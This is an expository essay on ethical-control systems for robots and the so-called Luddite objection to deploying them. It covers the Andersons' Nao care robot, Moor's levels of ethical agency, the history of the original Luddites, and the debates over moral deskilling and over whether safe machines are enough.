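# The Luddite objection to ethical-control systems in robots, and the replies to it

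## What ethical-control systems are and what their critics oppose

An ethical-control system is software, built into a machine or added as an outer layer, that checks the machine's next action against ethical or legal rules. It can then permit, change or block the action. Engineers and philosophers have proposed such systems for care robots, cars and weapons, and have built several dozen, mostly as prototypes. Other engineers and philosophers think nobody should deploy them. People who disagree with these critics have sometimes called them Luddites, after the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the 1810s.

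One early system decides what a robot should do when a competent adult patient refuses a scheduled dose of medicine. The robot can accept the refusal, come back later and ask again, or report the refusal to a doctor. The computer scientist Michael Anderson and the philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson programmed Nao, a humanoid robot made by the French company Aldebaran Robotics, to choose among these options. They describe the system in *Robot Be Good* (Anderson and Anderson, 2010).

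Ordinary safety engineering keeps the robot from walking into the patient, limits the force of its arm and guards against the wrong pill. It does not determine whether the robot should ask a third time. A plain reminder device would follow a timer and beep every fifteen minutes, whether the pill was a vitamin or a heart drug.

The Andersons' software instead balances three duties: to secure the benefit of the medicine, to prevent the harm of missing it, and to respect the patient's autonomy, which the robot violates if it nags or if it reports the refusal too soon. The overseer, typically a doctor, enters five things about each drug:

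- the time of the dose
- the greatest harm that could follow from missing it
- how long that harm would take to arrive
- the greatest good to expect from taking it
- how long before that good is lost

From these figures the robot calculates how far each possible action satisfies or violates each duty, and the values change as the hours pass. By this calculation, the best action is at first to leave the patient alone and later to give another reminder. The robot e-mails the overseer only once the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

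The Andersons used a learning program to set the tipping point. They gave it cases on which ethicists agree, with each duty scored from −2 (severely violated) to +2 (fully satisfied), and it searched for a principle that fitted them. Their original test concerned a health worker who must decide whether to try to change the mind of a patient who has refused treatment. The Andersons supplied four of the eighteen possible cases, and the resulting principle gave the agreed answer in the other fourteen. In the version used in Nao, a care robot should challenge a patient's decision whenever accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would severely violate the duty to promote the patient's welfare. *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot* (Anderson, Anderson and Berenz, 2018) later extended the approach, in simulation and on a real robot.

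### Machine ethics and the artificial moral agent

Work on ethical-control systems belongs to machine ethics, the research field that tries to make machines behave ethically through their own processing. In their 2011 edited collection *Machine Ethics*, Anderson and Anderson distinguish this field from older work on ethics for people who use machines, which leaves those people responsible for preventing misuse.

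Accounts differ on who coined the name "machine ethics". Van Wynsberghe and Robbins (2018), in *Critiquing the Reasons for Making Artificial Moral Agents*, trace it to an article that Mitchell Waldrop published in 1987, while the Andersons credit J. Storrs Hall in 2000 in their timeline. In autumn 2005 the AAAI, the main American association for artificial intelligence research, held a symposium on machine ethics, and Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *The status of machine ethics*, reported on what the computer scientists and philosophers presented there. Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen's book *Moral Machines* followed in 2009. By 2020 Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020), in *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, found 49 papers that described 48 ethical machines in enough detail to classify.

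An artificial moral agent, or AMA, is a machine that makes moral judgments about a situation and acts on them without real-time human input. Nao is a very simple AMA when it runs its ethics software, which is an ethical-control system. *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019) credits Wallach and Allen's book with "artificial moral agent", the field's central term, although Allen had already used it in the title of a 2000 paper.

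Writers define the term differently. Formosa and Ryan, in *Making Moral Machines*, require that the machine takes in information from its surroundings, makes ethical judgments on its own, and can adapt them to complex and new situations. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins require moral reasoning that aims beyond safety and security. Reiter, Norman and colleagues, in *Artificial Moral Agents* (2025), quote a much looser definition, under which a machine qualifies if it can at least avoid immoral behavior. A cash machine might meet this definition, but it would certainly not meet van Wynsberghe and Robbins's. Two people arguing about whether to build AMAs may therefore be thinking of quite different machines.

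### Moor's four levels

The usual scale for classifying machines by how ethics enters into what they do comes from the philosopher James Moor. He proposed its four categories in 2006 and restated them for general readers in 2009, in *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*.

An **ethical impact agent** is any machine whose actions have good or bad consequences for people, whether or not anyone intended them. Moor's example is the robot camel jockey used in Qatar, which reduced the need to exploit children as riders.

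An **implicit ethical agent** is a machine whose designers made it act safely and acceptably without representing any ethical principle in it. A cash machine, for example, pays out the right sum because its programmers made it count correctly. This is consistent with honesty, although its program contains no principle of honesty.

An **explicit ethical agent** represents ethical principles and uses them to choose its actions. Nao is one because its program contains the three duties and a principle for ranking them when they conflict.

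A **full ethical agent**, such as a normal adult human being, is an explicit ethical agent that also has consciousness, intentionality (the capacity to have thoughts about things) and free will. Moor did not expect robots of this kind in the foreseeable future, if ever.

Hardly anyone objects to implicit ethical agents. Formosa and Ryan point out that nobody disputes the case for safe and reliable machines, and they reserve the term AMA for explicit and full agents. Moor recommended explicit agents as the proper goal of research because he thought full agency was too high an aim, at least for the time being, and implicit agency too low. Most of the dispute over ethical-control systems is about explicit agents.

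The line between implicit and explicit agents can blur. Formosa and Ryan class a kettle with a circuit breaker as implicit, and an imaginary self-driving car as explicit. The car is programmed to treat the action that maximizes total happiness as the right one, so when a crash is unavoidable, it counts the pedestrians in each lane and swerves towards the smaller number. They call the car's ethics simplistic and think engineers could probably build it already. Like Nao, it could handle only one kind of moral problem. Formosa and Ryan distinguish such machines from a general-purpose moral agent, which they regard as a much more distant prospect.

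### Three ways to build one

In a *top-down* design, programmers write an ethical theory or a set of rules into the machine, which uses them to choose its actions. The pedestrian-counting car works this way, and so would a robot programmed with Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics.

In a *bottom-up* design, developers train a system on many examples of acceptable and unacceptable conduct until it can classify new ones, much as they would train it to recognize cats. Marcello Guarini proposed using neural networks for this in 2006. A year earlier, Rafal Rzepka and Kenji Araki had suggested mining the web for what people have considered acceptable in the past.

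*Hybrid* designs combine fixed principles with learning. The Andersons' system took its duties from medical ethics and learned from cases how to rank them. The roboticist Ronald Arkin designed an ethical governor to check a weapon's decision to fire against the rules of war before the weapon fires. The governor is also part of a hybrid system, because a companion module can tighten its constraints based on results.

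### Systems that fit the definition today

Nao's program could choose among only a handful of actions. Robots that run on large language models can take almost any instruction, and their developers can write the rules in ordinary English. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind took this approach in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025). The model's prompt starts with a list of rules, called a "constitution", followed by an image of the scene, a description of the robot's job and a proposed instruction. The model must answer whether the instruction violates the constitution.

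In one test, a robot chef with a customer waiting is told to leave the kitchen with the stove still on. The model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, flagged a violation, citing the fire hazard and the rule about hazards, and proposed turning the stove off before leaving. People had also labeled the instruction undesirable. Across the benchmark, the model agreed with human judgments 84.3 percent of the time when it used the best of the constitutions that the team generated from data.

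A check of this kind sits above a robot's older safety controls. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (2026) separates action safety, which keeps a robot's movements within physical limits, from decision safety, which concerns whether an action is appropriate given its context and meaning. It also includes human-centered safety, which concerns whether people find the robot predictable, understandable and trustworthy over time. Google's robots use a similar layered approach. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes layers that run from reasoning about the meaning of an action, through respectful dialogue, down to collision avoidance. Gemini Robotics 2, the successor to Gemini Robotics 1.5, was released on July 30, 2026 with a new safety evaluation for robots acting as agents (*ARC*, 2026).

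A robot with a written constitution is an explicit ethical agent on Moor's scale, since its prompt contains the rules and the model applies them to the case. Whether it counts as an AMA under van Wynsberghe and Robbins's definition depends on what the rules cover. A robot that only refuses to leave a stove burning is a safe robot, while one whose constitution also covered fairness or privacy would have a better claim to be an AMA.

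Chatbots trained on written principles are harder to classify. The clearest example is Claude, Anthropic's language model. *Living constitutions* (2026) compares two versions of the document that guides its training. The 2023 version consisted of short, precise rules drawn from sources as varied as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Apple's terms of service. An AI judge used each rule to decide which of several candidate responses to prefer, and the model was trained on those preferences. The current version emphasizes broad values such as wisdom and virtue, and aims at good judgment more than obedience to fixed rules.

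The method seems to combine top-down and bottom-up design, since people wrote the principles but the model learns its behavior from training examples. Formosa and Ryan might count such a system as an explicit agent, because they include neural networks trained on ethical data that can adjust their behavior to new situations. Brophy (2025) is more reserved in *Black Box Deployed*. He argues that earlier writers on AMAs assumed transparent, rule-based programs, whereas a language model reproduces patterns from its training data and may generate its explanation after the fact. He describes these systems as "simulating moral agency" and proposes to assess them by what they do, using ten criteria that include sensitivity to context and openness to correction.

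### Four things a critic may oppose

Someone who dislikes this whole line of work may be objecting to any of four things, and can consistently accept the rest.

A critic can oppose the research itself. The philosopher Ryan Tonkens comes close to this position. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins read him as holding that the effort is pointless because people will never agree on which ethical theory to program. Few critics go that far, and some doubts about using artificial moral agents (AMAs) come from within the field. Alan Winfield, a roboticist who signed the machine ethicists' joint reply to van Wynsberghe and Robbins, studies whether a computer can model moral behavior at all, and remains skeptical about releasing AMAs into the real world.

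Some critics also object to the words "ethical" and "moral". Amanda Sharkey, a robot ethicist, wants engineers to build "safe" machines and to call them that. Noel Sharkey has described "moral" as a linguistic Trojan horse because it brings in human concepts that have no counterpart in the computer. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins add that the word encourages users to believe the robot cares about them. A critic of this kind could accept all of Nao's code and ask only that the system be called something else. Many people who favor the research also worry about vocabulary. Fabio Fossa, another signatory of the joint reply, makes it a main theme, and Tolmeijer and colleagues write "ethical machine" instead of using the term AMA.

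Van Wynsberghe and Robbins call for a moratorium on commercializing robots that supposedly have ethical reasoning skills, while academics continue to study them.

The last target is **use in one domain**. War has drawn the most attention, but the same reasoning applies elsewhere. Adam Poulsen, who supports explicit AMAs in elderly care, would keep them out of surgical robots because an ethical decision in the middle of an operation could injure the patient. The Andersons would keep a human in the loop wherever there is no agreement on the ethics. In Moor's everyday example, a robot might be competent to choose a person's next meal, but the person could still reasonably prefer to choose it.

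The Luddite objection, as its critics call it, is that nobody should deploy ethical-control systems. It concerns sale and use, and a person can hold it while supporting research on the systems. Outright champions and opponents of the systems are fairly rare in the recent literature. Of ten papers from 2017 to 2024 that Reiter and colleagues reviewed, one openly advocated artificial moral agents (AMAs), two argued against them and seven took no side.

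The case against deployment draws on six objections:

- **Moral skill.** People who hand moral judgments to machines will get worse at making them.
- **Safety.** Safe machines are enough, and an ethics module brings risks of its own.
- **War.** An ethical check in the software does not make it acceptable for a weapon to select and attack people by itself.
- **Overruling the user.** A machine that refuses an order takes a decision away from the person entitled to make it.
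- **Liability.** When the machine judges wrongly, there may be nobody who can fairly answer for the harm.
- **Moral agency.** Machines cannot make moral decisions, whatever their software computes.

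## The charge of Luddism and the loss of moral skill

In everyday English, a Luddite is someone who dislikes new technology because it is new. Critics of ethical-control systems who objected only on that ground would need no answer, since a dislike is not an argument. The original Luddites, who broke machines, had more specific complaints, including the loss of skilled work. That complaint reappears in the debate over robots as the worry about losing moral skill.

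### What the machine-breakers objected to

The Luddites were skilled textile workers, mostly in the Midlands and the north of England. Binfield (2004), who edited a collection of their writings, dates their activity from March 1811 to April 1817, with the most intense period over by 1813.

Luddism began among the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, who made stockings on knitting frames that most of them rented. A traditional stocking came off the frame as a single tube. Some hosiers, the merchants who controlled the trade, had begun to use a wider frame to produce flat cloth that could be cut up and sewn into cheap stockings. The historian Adrian Randall (2006) points out in *'Engines of Mischief'* that knitters had long used wide frames to make pantaloons and other goods without objection. They objected to the "cut-ups", which were poor stockings, needed little training to make, and threatened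 the price of proper ones. They also objected to "colts", workers hired without the seven-year apprenticeship required by law.

The sabotage began early in 1811, when knitters broke into workshops and removed the jack wires from the frames they objected to, which stopped the machines without wrecking them. On 11 March, after a demonstration in Nottingham, a crowd in the village of Arnold smashed fifty frames. Two weeks later the town's hosiers recommended paying the old prices for properly made stockings, and the agreement seems to have held through the summer. The attacks resumed in November, when trade worsened and more hosiers turned to wide frames.

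The newspaper *Nottingham Review* reported that December that the frames were not a new design, and that the men broke them because the frames produced worthless and deceptive goods. The knitters even thought the law allowed them to do this. Marxists Internet Archive's *England History. The Luddites and the Combination Acts* reproduces their declaration of 1 January 1812, which cites a royal charter as giving them power to destroy frames that made articles "in a fraudulent and deceitful manner".

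In Yorkshire the Luddites came closer to opposing the machine itself. The croppers there finished woollen cloth by cutting its nap with hand shears weighing forty or fifty pounds. The shearing frame required less skill to do the same job, though according to Binfield it never matched the quality of hand work. A letter signed "Ned Ludd", the movement's imaginary leader, gave one owner until the end of the following week to pull down his "detestable Shearing Frames". In Lancashire the main target was the steam-powered loom, which employers were using to cut weavers' wages.

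*What the Luddites Really Fought Against*, in Smithsonian Magazine, quotes Binfield as saying that the Luddites "were totally fine with machines". This is truer of the Luddites in Nottingham than of those in Yorkshire. Randall calls resistance to labour-saving technology the one feature that all the Luddites shared, but he rejects the picture of them as blindly hostile to change, which he traces to the Victorians' pride in industry.

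Besides violence, the Luddites used formal petitions, public protests, and letters to officials and industrialists, according to the National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*. The government sent troops and made machine-breaking a capital crime, and in January 1813 the authorities hanged 17 men at York. Binfield thinks repression only partly explains why the movement ended. The government also lifted wartime trade restrictions that had closed foreign markets, food became somewhat cheaper, and some employers made concessions on wages and the use of machines. That economic relief helped end the movement suggests the Luddites did not simply hate machinery.

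### How the label reached the debate about robots

*Why the future doesn't need us* (Joy, 2000) is an essay that Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published in *Wired* magazine in April 2000. Joy describes reading a passage headed "The New Luddite Challenge" in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. The passage predicts that people will hand more and more decisions to machines because machines decide better. It predicts that society will then become so complex that nobody can make the decisions unaided, and that switching the machines off will amount to suicide. Joy then found that the passage was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people and gravely injured a friend of Joy's. Joy wrote that Kaczynski was clearly a Luddite, but that saying so did not dismiss his argument.

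Joy himself feared machines and organisms that can copy themselves. Unlike a bomb, which goes off once, a self-replicating robot or engineered microbe could multiply beyond anyone's control, and a small group with the right knowledge might be able to make one. The only realistic defence he saw was "relinquishment", meaning limiting the development of the most dangerous technologies by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. As a precedent, he cited the United States' unilateral decision to give up biological weapons. He admitted that verifying relinquishment would be much harder for technologies with a large commercial market.

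Joy denied being a Luddite, and his career supports that, since he wrote a widely used text editor and helped put the Unix operating system on the internet. But his proposal is more drastic than the moratorium on sales that van Wynsberghe and Robbins want.

Selmer Bringsjord, an AI researcher at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, took Joy's essay as a challenge to machine ethics. In a set of lecture slides, Bringsjord (2006), in *Powerful, Immoral Robots Loom ... Logic to the Rescue!*, asks how people can know in advance that robots in hospitals and on battlefields will always behave ethically. He sums up Joy's answer as "We can't." His own answer has four steps:

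1. Human overseers choose an ethical theory, principles or rules.
2. Logicians translate the choice into deontic logic, a formal language for what is permitted, forbidden and obligatory.
3. Programmers turn that logic into working software.
4. The robot performs an action only if the software can prove that the chosen code permits it, with a proof that people can read in ordinary English.

Bringsjord's example is an intensive care unit with two robots. One looks after a patient on life support, and the other a stable patient who badly needs an expensive painkiller. The robots could end the life support or delay the drug. Bringsjord writes several rival codes in logical notation, so that an overseer can work out what each would lead to before installing it. The strictest code forbids both actions, and he derives a good outcome from it. He thought machines at that time reasoned too poorly to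 manage without human help, so he did not propose leaving the robots unsupervised.

If the method works, it would reassure people about robots whose owners want them to behave well and have chosen a decent code. But Joy was worried about accidents with self-replicating machines and about owners who don't want their robots to behave well. Such an owner, a terrorist for example, would not install the code. Bringsjord nearly conceded this in a fuller reply to Joy in 2008. He argued that Joy's argument about robots fails, but that people should fear what some humans may do with robots.

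The phrase "neo-luddite dystopia" comes from *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, a survey by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner of their laboratory's work on ethical robots. They hope that building ethical behavior into robots from the start will avoid the dystopia "espoused by" Joy, without accepting the utopias of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec. "Espoused" seems an odd choice, because Joy was trying to prevent that future. They share some of his concerns in their introduction, where they warn against what the mathematician Norbert Wiener called "gadget worship" and ask what humanity is becoming as robots spread. But they look for a technical solution, whereas Joy wanted to stop development.

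The charge reached its widest audience through the Luddite Award, which the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a research institute in Washington, gives each year for the worst obstruction of new technology. ITIF (2015) announced ten nominees that December. Among them were advocates of a ban on "killer robots", including the physicist Stephen Hawking and the linguist Noam Chomsky. Other nominees included a paper industry that opposed electronic labeling, states that limited automatic license plate readers, and a nonprofit that fought genetically modified food. The public voted for a month, and "alarmists" who warned of an AI apocalypse won with 27 percent of the vote.

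ITIF's report on the nominees describes neo-Luddites as people who want a world largely free of risk, innovation or uncontrolled change. That hardly describes Hawking or Elon Musk, the two best-known winners. ITIF's president, Robert Atkinson, agreed when he announced the result that neither was personally a Luddite, and he called both pioneers of science and technology. ITIF complained that they had frightened the public and policymakers, which could reduce investment in AI and so hold back productivity and wages.

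### Whom the charge fits

Atkinson makes a real argument about the effects of raising an alarm, but it leaves open whether the alarm is justified. A campaigner who thinks that no weapon should choose its own human targets could accept all of Atkinson's claims about productivity and still want the ban.

In February 2016, ACM Ubiquity's *Spike those "Luddite" Awards* replied by comparing the prize with the Golden Fleece Awards, with which Senator William Proxmire mocked supposedly wasteful government spending from 1975 to 1988. Proxmire's awards often ridiculed publicly funded research, and the film executive Ed Catmull later argued that fear of humiliation had discouraged researchers from taking risks. The foundation, which wants more innovation, had therefore adopted a method with a record of discouraging it. The article also rejects the premise that all innovation is good, and asks whether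 the supporters of the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons were Luddites too. It expresses some sympathy for the foundation and describes several popular fears, such as those about vaccines, as unfounded, but holds that the honest response to such fears is to show where they are wrong.

Other writers have tried to rehabilitate the word "Luddite". Brian Merchant, a journalist who wrote a book on the Luddites, says in National Geographic's *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against the machine … literally* that they were protesting against how factory owners used technology to erode wages and working conditions and to make craftsmen answer to bosses. An interview published by the Rochester Institute of Technology gives a similar account, in which the workers rose up only after protesting and then lobbying Parliament had failed. Binfield is less keen on reviving the word. He thinks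 that anyone who uses it outside its own time, whether as an insult or with pride, ignores the particular conditions of the 1810s.

The phrase "Luddite objection" has no settled meaning in the literature. Almost none of the people who oppose ethical-control systems are Luddites in the popular sense. Joy comes closest because he wanted to restrict research as well as products, but even he objected to particular technologies for stated reasons. Campaigners against autonomous weapons oppose only one use of robots, and Amanda Sharkey wants engineers to keep building safe robots.

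The historical sense of "Luddite" fits better. The Nottingham knitters accepted the wide frame and objected to inferior goods that passed for proper stockings. Critics who say that "moral" robots have no morality, and that the word misleads buyers, are making a similar complaint. Either complaint may be wrong, but somebody has to examine the product to find out.

### Moral deskilling

Formosa and Ryan write that the Luddites were right to fear that new machines would replace their weaving skills, but that losing moral skills is a different matter. Green, in *Artificial Intelligence, Decision-Making, and Moral Deskilling*, defines moral deskilling as the loss of skill at making moral decisions through lack of experience and practice. Green credits the idea to a 2015 paper by the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who had already worked it out in detail for soldiers at a 2013 conference on cyber conflict.

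*The Future of Military Virtue* (Vallor 2013) begins with Aristotle's view that people acquire virtues by practice. A child learns honesty by telling the truth, at first under the guidance of an honest person. With enough practice, a person comes to see what honesty requires in a new situation, including whom to tell, when, and how much. Virtue also requires acting reliably and for good reasons, but a person without this skill will often do wrong even with the best intentions.

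Soldiers exercise moral skill when they decide whom to target, when to hold fire and how much force to use. If machines take over these decisions, soldiers no longer get the practice. Over time, Vallor argues, the profession could lose both the skill and the virtues that depend on it, such as courage, honor and compassion.

The usual safeguard is to keep a human "on the loop", supervising the machine with the power to veto its actions. Vallor doubts that this would preserve much. Some systems in use in 2013 gave the operator a fraction of a second to object, and military planners expected one person to supervise dozens or hundreds of drones. People also tend to trust a computer's judgment over their own (automation bias). More fundamentally, a person must learn to make a kind of decision before they are fit to overrule one. This takes practice, mistakes, and correction by people who already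 know how. The first supervisors of an automated force would have learned as soldiers, but it is not clear where their successors would learn.

Vallor argues that something would be lost even if Arkin's most hopeful prediction came true and robots applied lethal force with fewer errors than the best-trained soldiers. She accepts that a fall in civilian deaths would have to count in any moral assessment. In her view, though, ideals of military virtue restrain soldiers, help them live with what they have done, and allow civilians to welcome them home. They also distinguish an army from a gang of killers. Where armies abandon these ideals, as in Rwanda and Srebrenica, she sees distrust damaging the peace for generations.

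She considers the objection that soldiers in combat rarely have time for moral reflection. She replies that expertise matters most when time is short, because an expert sees the right course quickly, without working through a rule. An army in which nobody in the chain of command has that ability is much more likely to commit an atrocity, however good its rules of engagement. She also concedes that officers can lose the habit of judgment just as easily by following checklists and legal templates as by relying on computers.

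Most of this argument applies to automation in general. A weapon with no ethics software also takes the decision away from the soldier, and a simple pill reminder spares a nurse the same visit that Nao would. An ethical-control system adds a reason to delegate more. A hospital that would never leave a patient's refusal of heart medicine to a pill reminder might leave it to Nao. The robot refers only the serious refusals to a doctor and settles the milder ones itself. A new nurse could have learned from those milder cases when to insist and when to leave someone alone.

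Formosa and Ryan accept that the worry is important, but argue that it is a reason to limit how people use these machines rather than reject them. A single artificial moral agent in a laboratory would not deskill anyone. The danger arises only when such machines are widespread and people hand over much of their moral work to them. Formosa and Ryan advise particular caution about care work, where carers exercise important moral skills and patients are often vulnerable. Elsewhere, they say, people would still have plenty of opportunities to practice moral skills in their relationships, in deciding how to live, and through literature and video games. Machines could also contribute to a discussion as advisers and leave the final decision to a person.

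They also argue that if machines became much better than people at moral decisions, it would be perverse to refuse to build them just so that people could go on making worse decisions. They compare this with driving, which they say people should give up if self-driving cars turn out to be much better at it.

This reply answers anyone who values moral skill only as a source of personal satisfaction. It is less effective against Vallor's point about supervisors. Someone has to judge whether the machine's decisions are better and notice if they get worse, which takes the same skill that is in danger of being lost. The comparison with driving fails here because investigators can count crashes without being good drivers, but someone must judge which refusals were handled wrongly before anyone can count them.

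It is also uncertain whether moral skill carries over from one setting to another. Formosa and Ryan's remedies assume that it does, at least in part, so a person who reads novels and argues with friends will stay competent on the ward. They also suggest virtual environments in which people could face hard choices without real consequences. Vallor is doubtful about simulators for the engineers and supervisors of automated weapons, because a simulation may lack the detail and moral weight of the real thing. She holds that a supervisor needs practice in decisions of the same or a similar kind.

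Still, her recommendations are not far from theirs. She thinks a complete retreat from automated warfare might be ideal but is unlikely to happen. She would prefer to automate only where human judgment is consistently and gravely inadequate, and to leave real decisions to soldiers everywhere else. Computers could give soldiers better information about the moral features of a battlefield, or show them how their habits compare with the standards of their profession. Her later paper, *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (Vallor, 2015), extends the argument to social robots and new media. She concludes that the same technologies could improve people's moral skills as well as weaken them, although market and cultural forces do not currently favor improvement.

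By this standard, some ethical-control systems take no moral practice away from people. Formosa and Ryan give the example of a car that must choose in a split second between hitting a tree, which would kill its passenger, and hitting a child. A human driver would act on instinct and so would get no moral practice from the choice. The objection is strongest where people now deliberate and learn from the results, as nurses and commanders do.

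### The evidence for deskilling

As Vallor says, whether a given machine has this effect is an empirical question that depends on how people use it. Such predictions have a mixed record. Factory machinery did devalue machinists' skills, but office computers freed many workers from filing and copying to do more demanding tasks. In the 1920s some people feared that the telephone would isolate everyone and ruin their capacity for moral interaction.

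Recent writing about war has restated the prediction firmly but done little to test it. Güneysu (2026), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Rise of Violence without Moral Restraints*, calls moral deskilling a tangible threat. He expects autonomous weapons to make military personnel become lax, and military ethics to fade over a longer period, because soldiers normally acquire its virtues through repeated practice on the job. This is the mechanism Vallor describes. Güneysu argues for it but does not measure anyone's judgment before and after the weapons are introduced.

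Rebera and Wood (2025) are more optimistic about military virtue. They argue that the moral performance of drone pilots in Ukraine clearly demonstrates that virtue still matters in ethical decisions, and conclude that armies should keep teaching soldiers to be virtuous warriors. The example is evidence against the idea that fighting through a screen is enough to destroy moral judgment. It is weaker evidence about deskilling, because a pilot who flies a drone and chooses its target still gets the practice that Vallor wants to protect. A better test of deskilling would be a unit whose soldiers had to choose targets themselves after their weapons had done so for several years.

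A hospital could run a safer version of that test. Researchers could give the same difficult cases of patients refusing treatment to nurses who had worked beside a robot like Nao for a year and to nurses who had not, then compare the decisions each group makes without the robot. To score the decisions, they would need cases on which ethicists agree, and the Andersons collected some when they trained their system.

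## The safety objection: safe machines are enough, and ethical ones add risk

Engineers have long kept machines from hurting people without giving them ethics. A guard covers a lawn mower's blades, and a sensor stops an elevator door from closing on a passenger. People also keep machines out of places where they would be dangerous, which is why nobody runs a chainsaw in a daycare center. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want robots to be handled the same way. They write that machine ethicists are the first to propose moral reasoning as the solution to a safety problem.

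The safety objection is that an ethics module adds nothing worth having to a machine that is already safe, and that the module is itself a hazard. A critic can hold either claim alone, since a module could be useless but harmless, or useful but dangerous.

### What "moral" adds to "safe"

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins are responding to the roboticist Matthias Scheutz, who wrote that the only way to minimize harm is to build morally competent robots. He thinks almost any everyday situation can become morally charged, because what a robot does or fails to do might hurt someone. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that this standard is far too broad. Industrial robots have killed people, and a hacked household device could give a stalker or blackmailer someone's personal data. If the potential for harm were enough to make moral reasoning necessary, factory arms and refrigerators would all need it.

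Van Wynsberghe and Robbins distinguish between being in a morally charged situation and having a moral role in it. A therapy dog in a nursing home could hurt a resident, so its trainers make it safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason about ethics. Corti, an AI system that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, works where lives are at stake, but it only advises the operator, who decides what to do. They conclude that machine ethicists must either explain what makes their machines moral as well as safe, or stop calling them moral.

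Amanda Sharkey (2017), in *Can we program or train robots to be good?*, applies a similar test to machines that people have built. Alan Winfield's team programmed a small robot to keep other robots out of a hole, which she would call a safety measure. She would call the Andersons' work on Nao a patient reminder system. In her view, a situation calls for moral competence when the right answer is ambiguous and depends on understanding the people involved. A robot minding children would need this competence to judge when to praise or restrain a child, and a robot bartender would need it to decide whom to stop serving.

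Sharkey therefore accepts that some work requires more than safety, but she thinks the responsible course is to leave that work to people rather than robots. She also rejects the suggestion that engineers should build moral machines to discover their limits. She argues that nobody has to leave children with an unfeeling robot for long periods to learn that it would be bad for them.

Miller, Wolf and Grodzinsky, in *This 'Ethical Trap' is for Roboticists, Not Robots*, object to the word "ethical" for a different reason. They hold that a decision is ethical only if it helps the agent develop ethical expertise. In Sharkey's summary, the machine must sense the world, score how acceptable the situation is, and reprogram itself to do better next time. Winfield's robot does not meet this standard because it kept no record of its past decisions. A machine that did meet it would be harder to test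 for safety, because it would rewrite its own ethics.

The rescue robot could not save everyone. Miller and colleagues also write that making it more capable would have solved that problem, but making it more ethical would not have.

Formosa and Ryan reply that this is a false choice, since robots should be safe and capable as well as ethical. They describe three kinds of case in which safety is not enough. First, a robot that only avoids doing harm will not pull someone out of a river. Second, some harm may be unavoidable, as when a car must hit either one person or several, or a robot triage nurse has too little medicine for everyone who needs it. Third, safety can conflict with another value, as when a patient refuses treatment. Safety is enough for machines that never face such cases, such as toasters. For machines that do, Formosa and Ryan want the machine to decide only where leaving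 the decision to a person would be impossible, too slow or otherwise unsuitable.

The river case is the least convincing of these. A fire sprinkler also prevents harm that would follow from doing nothing, but it has no ethics. Engineers can specify rescue as a function like any other.

Conflicts between one person's safety and another's are harder, because more capable machines would make them rarer but not eliminate them. Someone must decide whose safety comes first, but that could be a legislator or a designer, and the machine could simply follow the resulting rule. Alejandro Rosas, a philosopher who contributed to the joint reply by Poulsen and colleagues, recommends this for self-driving cars. He thinks they should obey the law in a crash and do no moral reasoning of their own. Formosa and Ryan's argument is strongest where safety conflicts with a person's right to choose.

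### A patient refuses her medicine

Formosa and Ryan argue that a robot designed only for safety might try to make sure that a patient always takes her medicine. A safety engineer could fairly object that nobody has to build it that way. A simple timer could beep and record the missed dose. Like Corti, it would give information to a person, in this case a nurse, who would decide what to do.

But someone must choose how often the timer beeps and how many missed doses it records before it alerts the nurse. An alert after one missed vitamin would intrude on a competent adult for no good reason, but without an alert after a missed heart drug, the patient could die. Any setting trades her health against her right to be left alone, even if the manufacturer calls the timer a safety device.

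Rosas suggests a way to make that trade without an ethics module. He argues in the joint reply that today's healthcare robots need no moral reasoning, because programmers can turn ethical principles into plain rules that link facts to actions. A doctor could set the timer separately for each drug. It would never send a report about the vitamin, but for the heart drug it would remind the patient after half an hour and call the doctor after two hours. With only a few drugs, this device might behave exactly as Nao does. Its program would contain no duties, because the doctor would have done all the weighing in advance.

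The Andersons' approach becomes more useful as the number of choices grows. *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning* (Dennis and Fisher, 2018) describes a later version that chooses among six actions, such as reminding the patient, notifying an overseer and charging the robot's own battery. It compares them on features that include keeping commitments, respecting autonomy and preventing immobility. Writing a separate rule for every combination would be slow, and the programmers would probably miss some. A general principle covers combinations that nobody listed, although nobody has checked its answers in those cases. The system can also explain its choice by showing how two actions compared.

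Neither the timer nor Nao's original program checks why the patient refused. She may feel sick, or she may have decided after careful thought to stop treatment. Dennis and Fisher suggest that a robot may need to ask before it decides whether to intervene. In their example, a home-support robot whose owner smokes could confirm that the owner understands the dangers and, if so, say no more about it.

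Winfield's group tried a simple version of this in *Experiments in Artificial Theory of Mind* (2018). A robot calls out "danger!" to a second robot that stands in for a person. If the second robot replies that it has understood, the first reclassifies it from "irresponsible" to "responsible" and lets it continue toward the danger. An ordinary guard would stop people whether or not they knew about the danger, so this behavior does add something to safety. But it would be risky with real patients, because a confused person can also say "understood".

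### Unpredictable machines and restricted settings

Another argument for ethics modules is that complicated robots need some moral competence of their own. Engineers cannot predict everything such a robot will do in a new situation, so they cannot foresee every morally difficult case and program a response to it. Colin Allen and his co-authors wrote that as systems become more sophisticated and work in more kinds of places, they will increasingly need "ethical subroutines".

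Van Wynsberghe and Robbins reply that nobody has to put an unpredictable robot where it could hurt people. The designers of AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, may not know what move it will make next. This creates no moral problem, because AlphaGo can only play Go. They also consider the objection that people are unpredictable too, yet society trusts them with moral roles. They answer that society imprisons people who violate serious moral values, and that most people can assume a stranger will not deliberately harm them.

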